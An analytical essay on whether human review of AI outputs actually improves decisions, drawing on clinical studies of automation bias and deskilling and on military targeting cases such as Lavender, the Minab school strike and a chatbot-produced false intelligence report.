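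Green argues that if human checking doesn't work, rules requiring it also do harm, because they make a faulty system look safe enough to use. His main example is *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to use a score if it isn't allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, the court's worries about its errors remain.

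Oversight can also shift the blame. Police in Detroit arrested a man because of a clearly wrong facial recognition match. The companies behind the system and the police chief all blamed the investigators, although the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officers who followed it. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* adds that an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than plainly having no control. A nurse who finds a ranking odd may say nothing if she assumes that the doctor has already checked it.

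Green's objection applies more to the FDA's exemption than to the AI Act. Under the exemption, the clinician's ability to check the software replaces the regulator's review. The AI Act makes oversight one requirement among several, intended particularly for risks that remain after a system has met the others. Human checks also sometimes work, as in an evaluation Green cites where child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. Sterz and colleagues warn against dismissing oversight before asking what makes it effective.

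Green wants agencies to keep supervising algorithms, but to assume that human oversight doesn't work until they have evidence that it does. He found no policy that required such evidence in advance. Under his proposal, developers would first run cheap experiments with members of the public, then test the professionals who will use the system. Agencies would keep monitoring those professionals afterwards.

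The hospital could do this before it lets the program rank anyone, by giving its doctors 400 old rankings at the pace of a real night shift, with errors planted in 20 of them. It could then count how many errors the doctors caught and how many of the 380 sound rankings they wrongly changed. Even if they caught all 20 errors, by the rule of three their true miss rate could still be as high as 15%. They might also check more carefully than usual if they knew it was a test, so the hospital would have to keep planting errors, or checking past decisions, once the program was in use.

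Green adds a second stage, in which the public or an elected body reviews the agency's evidence and can refuse permission. Testing the doctors can't replace this review. Even a doctor who caught every error would be confirming a ranking by expected benefit, and the people who may one day need a bed might prefer the hospital to rank patients on a different basis.

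## When a human check improves decisions and when it worsens them

A hospital can plant errors in old rankings to measure how often each doctor corrects the program's errors and how often she changes its correct answers to wrong ones. Together with the program's own error rate, these rates determine whether her check makes patients safer.

### The arithmetic of a check

Suppose a program is wrong in a share *e* of cases, and a doctor reviews every output. She corrects a share *c* of the program's errors. She also overrules a share *o* of its correct outputs and so turns them into errors. The errors that reach patients are the ones she leaves and the ones she adds, which gives a joint error rate of

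*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*o*.

The table shows what happens in 10,000 cases if she corrects 40% of the program's errors and spoils only 3% of its correct outputs.

| Program's error rate | Program's errors | Doctor corrects | Doctor adds | Errors left | Joint error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2,000 | 800 | 240 | 1,440 | 14.4% |
| 5% | 500 | 200 | 285 | 585 | 5.85% |
| 1% | 100 | 40 | 297 | 357 | 3.57% |

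With the worst program, her check prevents more than a quarter of the errors. With a program that is wrong in 5% of cases, patients would be slightly safer without her, and with the best program she more than triples the number of errors.

Her check reduces errors only if *c*/*o* is greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*. If the program errs in 5% of cases, she must be more than 19 times as likely to correct a wrong output as to spoil a right one. If it errs in 1%, she must be more than 99 times as likely. This doctor is about 13 times as likely, so her check reduces errors only if the program errs in more than about 7% of cases. If a hospital switches to a more accurate program and its doctors check as well as they did before, a check that used to reduce errors can start to add them.

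These sums count every error equally, but if some errors do more harm than others, a check that adds errors overall can still be worth having. Suppose the program is wrong in 5% of cases, the 200 errors the doctor corrects are missed cancers, and the 285 she adds are unnecessary scans. Her check is worth having if a missed cancer is more than 1.4 times as bad as an unnecessary scan, which it surely is. A check that reduces the number of errors can also do more harm than good. If a colleague corrects 200 errors and spoils only 1% of the correct outputs, she adds 95 errors, and the total falls from 500 to 395. But if she corrects false alarms and adds missed cancers, her check does more harm than good when a missed cancer is more than about twice as bad as a false alarm.

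Automation bias lowers *c*, because a doctor who follows the program doesn't correct its errors. Under-reliance is the opposite fault. It means rejecting or ignoring correct output, and it raises *o*. A remedy for one can make the other worse. If the hospital warns its doctors not to trust the program, the doctor in the table might correct 60% of the program's errors but also wrongly reject 5% of its correct outputs. If the program is wrong in 5% of cases, 675 errors would then reach patients instead of 585.

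### Looking for the broken leg

The best reason to overrule a program is a rare and decisive fact that the program does not have. In Meehl's example, a professor won't go to the cinema this Tuesday because he has broken his leg. The nurse's note about the patient's sister contains such a fact if nobody entered it in the program. But a doctor who merely thinks that age should count for less is weighing the same facts as the program, and studies comparing formulas with experts suggest that she will often weigh them worse.

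Suppose 50 of the program's 500 errors happen because it lacked a fact of this kind. A doctor who overrules it only when she thinks she has such a fact corrects 45 of those errors, but wrongly overrules it in 10 of the 9,500 cases it got right. That leaves 465 errors. She corrects only 9% of the program's errors, compared with 40% for the doctor in the table, but her patients are safer because she adds so few errors of her own.

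A hunch can feel like a real exception, such as the broken leg. Dawes, Faust and Meehl found that people see too many exceptions, so before overruling a program, a doctor might ask herself whether she can name the fact behind her doubt and whether the program already had it. With an opaque program, the second question may be hard to answer, since a fact can be in the patient's record without the program giving it sensible weight. A rule of overruling the program only when it lacks a fact she can name would also have failed the pneumonia patients with asthma. Their asthma was already in the data, so a doctor who followed the rule would have left the program's error uncorrected.

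### Better than people, worse than the machine

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that measured how well people did alone, AI did alone and the two did together. On average, the combination did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely individual results are spread), but worse than whichever of the two was better alone, by 0.23 standard deviations.

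The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the combination outperformed both by 0.46, but when the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision.

In two experiments with the same set-up, the AI alone was right 73% of the time, but adding a person raised accuracy in one and lowered it in the other. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI, so they must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI, so they must have changed at least 5% of its correct answers to wrong ones. If they corrected 40% of its errors, that share rises to about a fifth. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust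 themselves.

If that is right, it strengthens Green's objection to asking staff to check an algorithm that predicts better than they do.

The pattern seems to hold for newer systems. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, such as chatbots, using 420 papers, hardly any of which were in the earlier set. People and AI together again did better than people alone (by 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (by 0.35). The second figure is less certain because only 171 of the 1,955 results include a measurement of the AI alone. AI agents also searched for and read the papers, and the researchers checked only 30 sampled papers at each stage.

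The two comparisons are useful for different decisions. A hospital deciding whether to give a doctor a program needs to know how she does without it, and on average the program helps. If the hospital is instead deciding whether to put a doctor in charge of a program, it needs to know how the program does alone, because on average adding the doctor makes the results worse when the program was the better of the two. Most of these experiments had little to do with medicine, though, and their results varied enormously, so a hospital can't assume the average result applies to it.

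### Following wrong advice

Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to win the radiologists' trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the least experienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, and about 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

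The most experienced group of radiologists corrected about 46% of the wrong suggestions and changed about 18% of the right ones to wrong ones. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, the joint-error formula gives a joint error rate of 29%, hardly better than accepting every suggestion. For the least experienced group, the rate is 38%. If the most experienced group behaved the same way with a system that was wrong in only 5% of cases, their final ratings would be wrong in almost 20%. They might behave differently, however, because, as Sánchez points out, the suggestions did not come from a real AI, they were wrong far more often than those of real systems, and no patient's care depended on the ratings.

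People can also make mistakes by trusting a program when it flags nothing. In another experiment in the same review, ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 sets of images, with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The sample is small, and the researchers had deliberately included many AI errors. But this is the kind of mistake the FDA feared when it reminded hospitals that a scan without an alert may still show a clot.

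Doctors who know that AI advice can be wrong can still be misled by it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 with 44 doctors who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They worked through six written cases and could choose to consult diagnostic advice from ChatGPT. Half the doctors received unaltered advice. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. The doctors with unaltered advice scored 85% on average and those with altered advice 73%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of each group chose to consult the model.

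If the altered cases account for the whole loss, the doctors lost about 28 points on each of them. The trial didn't include untrained doctors or doctors working without AI, so it can't show whether the course helped or whether half-wrong advice is worse than none.

Agreement with a wrong suggestion is also not always automation bias, since a doctor may make the same mistake without seeing it. Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) measured how often this happens in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. Thirteen Spanish family doctors held 260 spoken consultations with patients simulated by a language model. An AI assistant listened to every consultation but displayed its suggestions in only a randomly chosen subset. When its leading suggestion was wrong, doctors gave the same wrong diagnosis 56% of the time if they could see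 the suggestion and 39% of the time if they could not. So most of the agreement would have happened anyway, and the 17-point difference could be due to chance.

The assistant still helped overall. The doctors could submit up to three diagnoses, and the right one was among them in 75% of consultations with the assistant and 62% without it. One of the researchers works for the company that makes the assistant, and the doctors working without it had no other diagnostic aid, such as a reference work.

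The tendency may have little to do with machines. Sánchez also describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy about equally whether it supposedly came from an AI or a human expert.

### Good advice that goes unused

A doctor who rejects correct advice also harms patients, but her mistake is harder to notice because she seems to be exercising independent judgement. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) reported the best-known result of this kind in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*. In late 2023 they gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six difficult cases based on real patients. All the doctors could use their usual reference works, and half could also use GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. Experts scored the answers without knowing which group each doctor was in.

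Doctors scored a median of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. GPT-4 alone, using a prompt the researchers had carefully developed, scored 92%. It scored an estimated 16 points higher than the doctors without it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The trial did not establish why the doctors gained so little from GPT-4. They may have dismissed correct suggestions, or they may have asked worse questions than the researchers did and so never received them. The scoring may also have favoured the model, because it gave points for written evidence for and against each diagnosis, and a program can write out every finding in seconds. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so we can infer little about current models from the exact gap. Even so, the trial shows that people who use a program do not automatically score as well as it does.

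In the study by Bean and colleagues, members of the public also did much worse than the models they consulted. This was partly because they relied too little on the models, but also because some of them left out details the models needed.

Doctors do sometimes benefit. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes a trial in which 92 doctors decided how to manage five patients, again with or without GPT-4. According to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer over each case. At that rate, a doctor with 30 patients to review would need an extra hour.

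### What explanations do

An ideal explanation would lead a doctor to reject more of a program's wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones. In practice, explanations sometimes just make people more willing to agree with the program.

The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants decided whether patients with acute breathing failure had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without help, they were right about 73% of the time. Advice from a reasonably accurate AI raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when a heat map also showed which parts of the chest X-ray the AI had relied on.

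The researchers also trained some models to be biased. One nearly always predicted pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. Advice from the biased models lowered accuracy by 11.3 points, about four times as much as a good model without explanations had raised it. If more than a fifth of a hospital's patients got advice that bad, its clinicians would be better off with no advice. Clinicians who saw heat maps with the biased models' advice did no better than those who didn't, even though the maps should have exposed the bias by highlighting irrelevant things such as the thin bones of elderly patients. To use such a map, a clinician has to work out what it shows and also realise that bone density has nothing to do with pneumonia.

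This result weakens the case for the FDA's exemption for software whose basis a clinician can review, because showing the basis on the screen didn't protect the patients. But a heat map is a poor explanation, and Buijsman would say the result shows only what happens when people don't understand what they are looking at.

Explanations in words may help more. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists each diagnosed 20 cases from a short description and at least one scan. Some worked alone. The rest got advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with a short justification for each, or one diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. Radiologists given the step-by-step reasoning were right 12.2 percentage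 points more often than those who worked alone. The single diagnosis added 5 points and the list 2.5, but either gain could be due to chance.

The list also seemed to encourage automation bias. When the diagnosis at the top of the list was wrong, radiologists gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the justification was wrong too. They did so in 25% to 31% of cases when the AI gave a single wrong diagnosis, and in 30% when it gave a wrong diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. This is surprising, because doctors list possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too soon. Perhaps a list makes it look as though somebody has already considered the alternatives.

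GPT-4's accuracy differed between the three forms, which complicates the comparison. Its step-by-step diagnoses were right in 16 of the 20 cases, its single diagnoses in 15 and the first diagnosis on its lists in 13. The radiologists with step-by-step reasoning may have done better partly because they had better advice. Their advantage remained when the researchers adjusted for whether the advice was right, but it was no longer statistically significant when they compared only the cases where the three forms were all right or all wrong. The figures on automation bias also rest on just four to seven wrong diagnoses for each form, and these were not all for the same patients.

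Pooled results are also mixed. Vaccaro and colleagues found in their 2024 analysis that explanations made no significant difference. In their 2026 analysis, they found that people gained more from AI that explained itself, though the experiments with explanations may have differed in other ways. Even if explanations caused the gain, they may not have helped people find errors. When an AI is usually right, anything that persuades people to follow it will raise their accuracy.

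According to Columbia University's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, both doctors and laypeople deferred more to an AI when they saw its suggestion before forming their own view. The effect on doctors was particularly strong when the suggestion came with an explanation. Asking doctors to write down their own diagnosis first would avoid this, but would lose much of the time the program was supposed to save.

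Another approach is to tell doctors which answers to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 72 doctors with training in AI to two groups. Both got advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six written cases, and the advice on three of them contained deliberate errors. One group also saw how accurate ChatGPT generally is on medical tests, and a traffic-light rating of how likely each answer was to be right. That group scored 7.6 points higher (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

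The traffic light was based on the average rating from three other language models, so part of the benefit may have come from giving the doctors more models to rely on. Those models may also detect errors inserted by a researcher more easily than errors that language models tend to make themselves. If all four models are prone to the same error, the light will be green when that error occurs, and the doctor will get no warning.

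### What a written case leaves out

Many of these experiments used vignettes, which are short written descriptions of a patient. Vignettes make experiments fair because every doctor gets the same facts and the researchers know the right answer. But the model usually gets the same facts too, which removes most of the doctor's chances to use information the model lacks. The doctor can't notice that the patient is paler than yesterday or hear about the patient's sister. The doctor can only reweigh facts the model has already weighed, which is the kind of checking that people do worst. Vignettes may therefore understate what a doctor adds at the bedside.

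Goh and colleagues warn that GPT-4's score of 92% doesn't justify letting a model diagnose patients by itself, because people had already chosen what to write down, as with the o1 models in Boston.

In other ways, vignettes may make the doctor look better than she would in practice. She knows somebody is watching, she usually has several minutes for each case, and nobody interrupts her. Planted errors are also far more frequent than real ones, and a doctor who finds a mistake in every second or third answer has more reason to stay alert than one who hasn't seen a mistake in a month. But a mistake in an experiment hurts nobody, so she may try less hard than with a real patient.

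A vignette study also scores only the answers given, so researchers have to follow real patients to find out whether they fare better. A wrong first diagnosis may do no harm if a blood test corrects it the next morning, and a correct one doesn't help a patient who never gets the treatment.

### Trials with real patients

Some of the strongest evidence that AI can help doctors comes from breast screening. The MASAI trial in Sweden randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to the standard procedure, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to reading with AI support. According to Sánchez's summary of the results, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under the standard procedure, and had 44% less reading to do. Fewer women in the AI group were diagnosed with cancer between screening rounds (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76), though this difference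 could be due to chance. In both groups, readers correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women.

This trial is much better evidence than a vignette, although it did not measure deaths from breast cancer. It shows that radiologists do better with AI than without it. It can't show how much the radiologists added, because no group of women was assessed by the AI alone.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. An AI program can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In a trial by Repici and colleagues with 685 patients, the share of examinations that found at least one adenoma rose from 40% without the program to 55% with it. A Danish trial with 795 patients, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a rise from 47% to 59%. But *Impact of AI-aided colonoscopy in clinical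 practice*, another randomised trial, found no significant difference. Experienced doctors in that trial found adenomas in 43% of examinations without the program and 44% with it.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when the task is narrow and the doctor can check the output quickly. When the program draws a box around a spot on the bowel wall, the doctor can look at the spot and dismiss it in a second or two. To check a proposed diagnosis of a rare disease, she has to repeat much of the diagnostic work. The idea is plausible and fits both the screening trials and the disappointing result with GPT-4, but nobody has tested it directly. It also applies only to what the program flags. To check the rest of the bowel, the doctor has to search as carefully as she would without the program.

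There is less evidence on language models used with real patients. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 2,069 patients at two hospitals in western China. Before seeing a specialist, some patients talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with a possible diagnosis and suggested tests. Their consultations were 29% shorter, at just over three minutes instead of about four and a half, and both patients and doctors rated them more highly.

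Doctors spent about 15 seconds reading each of the chatbot's reports, so they may have simply adopted its conclusions. The researchers found no systematic difference between the notes of doctors who had seen a report and those of doctors who had not. This is somewhat reassuring, but it does not show that the doctors caught the chatbot's mistakes. If the chatbot was usually right, their notes would look much the same whether or not they were checking it. The trial's main results were about time and satisfaction, not whether patients got better.

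### Losing the skill to check

A doctor can correct a program only if she can still do the task herself, and she may lose that ability if the program does it for her. Suppose a program is wrong in 10% of cases, and she corrects 40% of its errors but wrongly changes 3% of its correct outputs. The combined error rate is 8.7%, so her check helps. If years of relying on the program reduce the share of errors she corrects to 25%, the combined rate rises to 10.2%, and patients would be better off without the check. Patients also depend on her skill when the program breaks down or the hospital has to switch it off.

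In 2025, Budzyń and colleagues published the first striking evidence of such a loss. They studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had started to use AI in some colonoscopies, and looked only at the examinations that the doctors did without it. The doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the centres introduced AI, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after. The doctors may have got used to waiting for the AI's box to appear. But the patients they examined without AI may also have changed, and Sánchez treats the result as an early signal that needs confirmation.

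A Norwegian trial did not confirm it. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. Among the six experienced doctors, the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the AI and 27.2% afterwards. Among the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with the AI. Once the researchers took the AI away, these doctors' results did not differ significantly from the starting level, after adjustment for differences between patients. They seem to have neither lost skill nor gained any lasting skill from using it.

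The two studies conflict less than they appear to. The Norwegian result for experienced doctors could also reflect a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. Three of the less experienced doctors did 25 examinations or fewer in the last phase. The studies also counted different things. Neither tested whether doctors became worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, the skill that matters most for oversight.

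Sánchez proposes that hospitals consider regularly testing what their doctors can do without AI. A decline in a single doctor's skill would be difficult to measure, because a hospital would need about 800 of her unaided examinations from before the AI arrived and 800 from afterwards to have an 80% chance of noticing a fall in her detection rate from 28% to 22%. The Polish doctors averaged 76 each in the two periods combined, so any one of them could have lost a fifth of her detection rate without her own figures clearly showing it.

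## Human control over the use of force

An officer who approves an airstrike on a computer's recommendation has much the same job as the doctor who confirms a ranking, but his performance is harder to check. A biopsy can show a radiologist that she missed a cancer. After a strike, outsiders may be unable to reach the site, and the army responsible decides what to publish. Much of the evidence about military AI therefore comes from anonymous sources who spoke to journalists, and it is weaker than evidence from a clinical trial.

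### From data to strike

Suppose an air force is considering whether to bomb a naval barracks. Satellites, intercepted messages and informants supply data, and an analyst adds the barracks to a database of possible targets. Software may combine this entry with other information, rank the targets and recommend a weapon for each. Planners estimate how many civilians the strike could kill, lawyers advise on whether it would be legal, and a commander approves or rejects it. If the commander approves, a crew launches the missile.

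People can intervene at every step, but they check different things. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that the law of war requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions to protect them. A lawyer applying these rules checks whether a barracks is a lawful target, but usually relies on the database to identify the building as a barracks. The crew may see only coordinates. If the original database entry is wrong, everyone after that can do their job properly and still destroy the wrong building.

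Once a person activates an autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks a target using its sensors and a description of what to look for. According to A News, the operator may not know which target it will strike, or when and where. The weapon identifies its target after the last human decision, so nobody can check the identification. An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. Many military drones are not autonomous, because a remote operator chooses what they attack.

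Software that only recommends targets leaves approval to the commander, but it can cut the time from finding a target to hitting it from hours to minutes or even seconds, according to a Financial Times column in The Straits Times. To judge whether approval amounts to control, it helps to ask whether a person was present, had time to think, had information from sources other than the machine, and could refuse.

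### Petrov's false alarm

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a bunker near Moscow when a new satellite warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. His job was to pass warnings up the chain of command. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks*, suggests he is the kind of person people have in mind when they want a human "in the loop" for nuclear weapons. Keating writes that Petrov did not alert his superiors, but by Petrov's own account he called them and reported a false alarm.

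He was right. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight on high clouds for the flames of rockets. We know his reasoning mainly from interviews he gave years later. He said that he was far from certain, but that a real attack would have involved hundreds of missiles, that he didn't trust the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launch.

His doubt was reasonable because false alarms can easily outnumber real ones when the event is rare, as they do in screening for a rare disease. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000 and that the system raised a false alarm on 1 night in 1,000. Even if it never missed a real attack, only about 1% of its alarms would be genuine. A warning system has to be extraordinarily reliable before its alarms about something so rare deserve belief.

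Petrov's story is weaker evidence for human control than it first appears. Another officer might have passed the warning on, and Petrov thought some of his colleagues would have. Some experts also doubt that Soviet leaders would have launched a strike without radar confirmation. A programmer could have written a rule to distrust a warning of only five missiles, though someone would have had to think of it beforehand.

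### Lavender's target lists

In April 2024 the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, reported that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to identify suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad in Gaza. The officers said that Lavender had marked up to 37,000 people early in the war, and that personnel often served as a "rubber stamp". One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, mostly to check that the target was a man.

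At that speed, one person could confirm all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The officers also said that a check of several hundred names had found about 10% to be wrong. If the same rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were listed wrongly. According to the report, Lavender could also flag police officers, relatives of militants and people who shared a militant's name. Checking that each target was a man would remove the women listed wrongly but miss most of the mistakes about men.

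The army denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether a person is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, and said that analysts had to verify independently that each target met international law and the army's own rules.

These accounts conflict about what Lavender was, but both could be partly true about the checks. An army can require an independent examination and still have officers who finish one in 20 seconds. Records of how long the reviews took, and how many targets the analysts rejected, would be better evidence of how the checks worked than the written rule. A 10% error rate would cover only mistakes about who the target was, not the neighbours or children who died in strikes on people whom Lavender had correctly identified.

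### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, missiles struck an elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. The school stood beside a compound of the Revolutionary Guard, an elite Iranian force, and had once been part of the military site.

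Commercial satellite images showed that walls separated the school from the compound by 2017. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes a football pitch and children's play markings that were also visible in the images by 2018. Most of what we know about the American side comes from unnamed people familiar with the Pentagon's investigation, which was still unreleased in October.

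Those sources say that an American analyst noted changes at the site in 2019, in a digital tool not linked to the official target database. Others reviewed the building several times in later years without updating the database, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (2026). President Trump first claimed without evidence that Iran was responsible. The Straits Times' *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data* reports that he then said he would accept the inquiry's results. In June he said he did not think the United States was to blame.

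The role of AI is less clear. American planners used the Maven Smart System, made by the data company Palantir. It combines information from many military and intelligence sources and speeds up work on possible targets. Officials told reporters that some staff had relied on Maven too heavily and expected it to flag old or conflicting intelligence. According to Zee News, there is no evidence that Maven malfunctioned or chose the school by itself. Palantir said it "is not responsible for the underlying data" and that nothing indicated a fault in its software.

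Both claims may be true, because software can work exactly as its makers intended while its users count on a check that nobody built into it. Palantir has since developed tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target, so such a check was evidently possible. But the check would have had to find the 2019 remark in another system, or recognise a playground in newer images.

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, about one every 86 seconds. Each target could have received more than 86 seconds of attention, because many people can work at once and much of the planning would have come earlier. But officials said the pace reduced the time for checks. In one eight-hour shift, 125 analysts could have compared 1,000 targets with recent images, spending an hour on each. A military able to carry out 1,000 strikes in a day could probably provide that many analysts.

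### A report about a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN in September 2026, Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported that an intelligence report had circulated in the American military that spring, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Four sources said that armed personnel were preparing to board the ship and that aircraft were already in the air when officials discovered that the report was false.

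Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* reports that an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo. The chatbot combined public information with secret intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to format the findings as a standard intelligence report, which commanders were used to treating as reliable.

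The whole account depends on CNN's sources. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions, and CNN could not establish which chatbot the analyst had used or what the ship was really carrying. One source said the incident "almost started a war", but the boarding never took place, so this is a judgement about how China would have reacted.

If the account is right, the second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Moving a chatbot's answer from a chat window into an official format makes it look as though somebody has already checked it. Jacquelyn Schneider, a former Air Force intelligence officer now at Stanford University, told Keating that bad analysts have always failed to question where their information came from, but that AI makes it easier to be confident while seeing less of the source.

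CNN's sources also said that comparable errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Hindustan Times' *How AI ‘almost started a war’ between US and China* notes that the American government has no single standard for verifying AI-generated information. Requiring every report to state which claims came from a chatbot would take little effort, and it would have shown the commanders what to question first.

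### A person was always present

The table gives the most likely answers to the four questions. For Lavender, it relies on what officers told +972, which the army disputes.

| Case | Person present? | Time to think? | Information from elsewhere? | Able to refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrov | Yes | A few minutes | Yes, including what a real attack should look like | Yes, at some risk to his career |
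| Lavender | Yes | About 20 seconds | Very little | Yes, but with little basis for it |
| Minab | Yes | Less than usual | It existed, but did not reach the commanders | Yes, but they saw no reason to |
| Chinese ship | Yes | Enough for a second look | Yes, once officials examined the source | Yes, and they did |

In all four cases a human was in the loop, so a rule requiring only a human's presence would have changed nothing. Nobody died in the two cases where somebody checked the machine's output against other information. Four famous cases can't prove a general rule, and we hear about near misses only when somebody notices the mistake. But the pattern fits the medical experiments, where people who had only the machine's information were poor at finding its errors.

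None of the four involved an autonomous weapon either. The machines supplied a warning, a list of names, a set of targets and a claim about cargo, and people decided what to do, so a ban on weapons that choose their own targets would not have applied to any of them.

### The case for letting weapons decide

Some attacks come too fast for anyone to approve each response. A missile flying just above the sea may appear over a ship's horizon about 25 kilometres away. At three times the speed of sound, roughly a kilometre per second, it reaches the ship in 25 seconds. If ten arrive together, an officer who must approve every shot has two and a half seconds for each.

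Warships have therefore carried automatic defences for decades. Laurent Gisel, who heads the weapons unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), accepts that their crews supervise the system without approving each shot. He says in Head Topics' *Red Cross calls for binding rules on autonomous weapons* that the risks are relatively limited on the high seas, against missiles with recognisable signatures. The task is narrow, like the defibrillator's, and the target is another machine.

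Even this task can go wrong when there are other aircraft in the sky. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery near the border between Iraq and Kuwait misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, killing the two men on board the jet.

People make similar mistakes even when they have good information. In July 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them. The roboticist Ronald Arkin uses this case to argue that people under stress interpret new information to fit what they already expect.

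Arkin argued more broadly in a 2009 book that autonomous weapons could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers do, because machines would not be angry, frightened or out for revenge. He cited a 2006 survey of American troops in Iraq in which about a tenth admitted to mistreating civilians or needlessly damaging their property, and fewer than half agreed that civilians should be treated with dignity and respect. He proposed an "ethical governor", a component that would block any attack the rules did not permit. He also supported a moratorium until machines could follow the laws of war better than soldiers.

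His best argument is about self-defence. Suppose a car drives towards a checkpoint at 50 kilometres an hour and is 100 metres away. The soldier has about seven seconds to decide whether the driver is a suicide bomber or a father who has missed the sign. A robot can let the car come closer, because if the driver is a bomber, only a machine is lost. But a remotely controlled robot has the same advantage. The father is safer because no soldier is in danger, even if a person makes the decision. Autonomy has an advantage over remote control when the enemy jams the radio link or when there are too many machines for people to steer.

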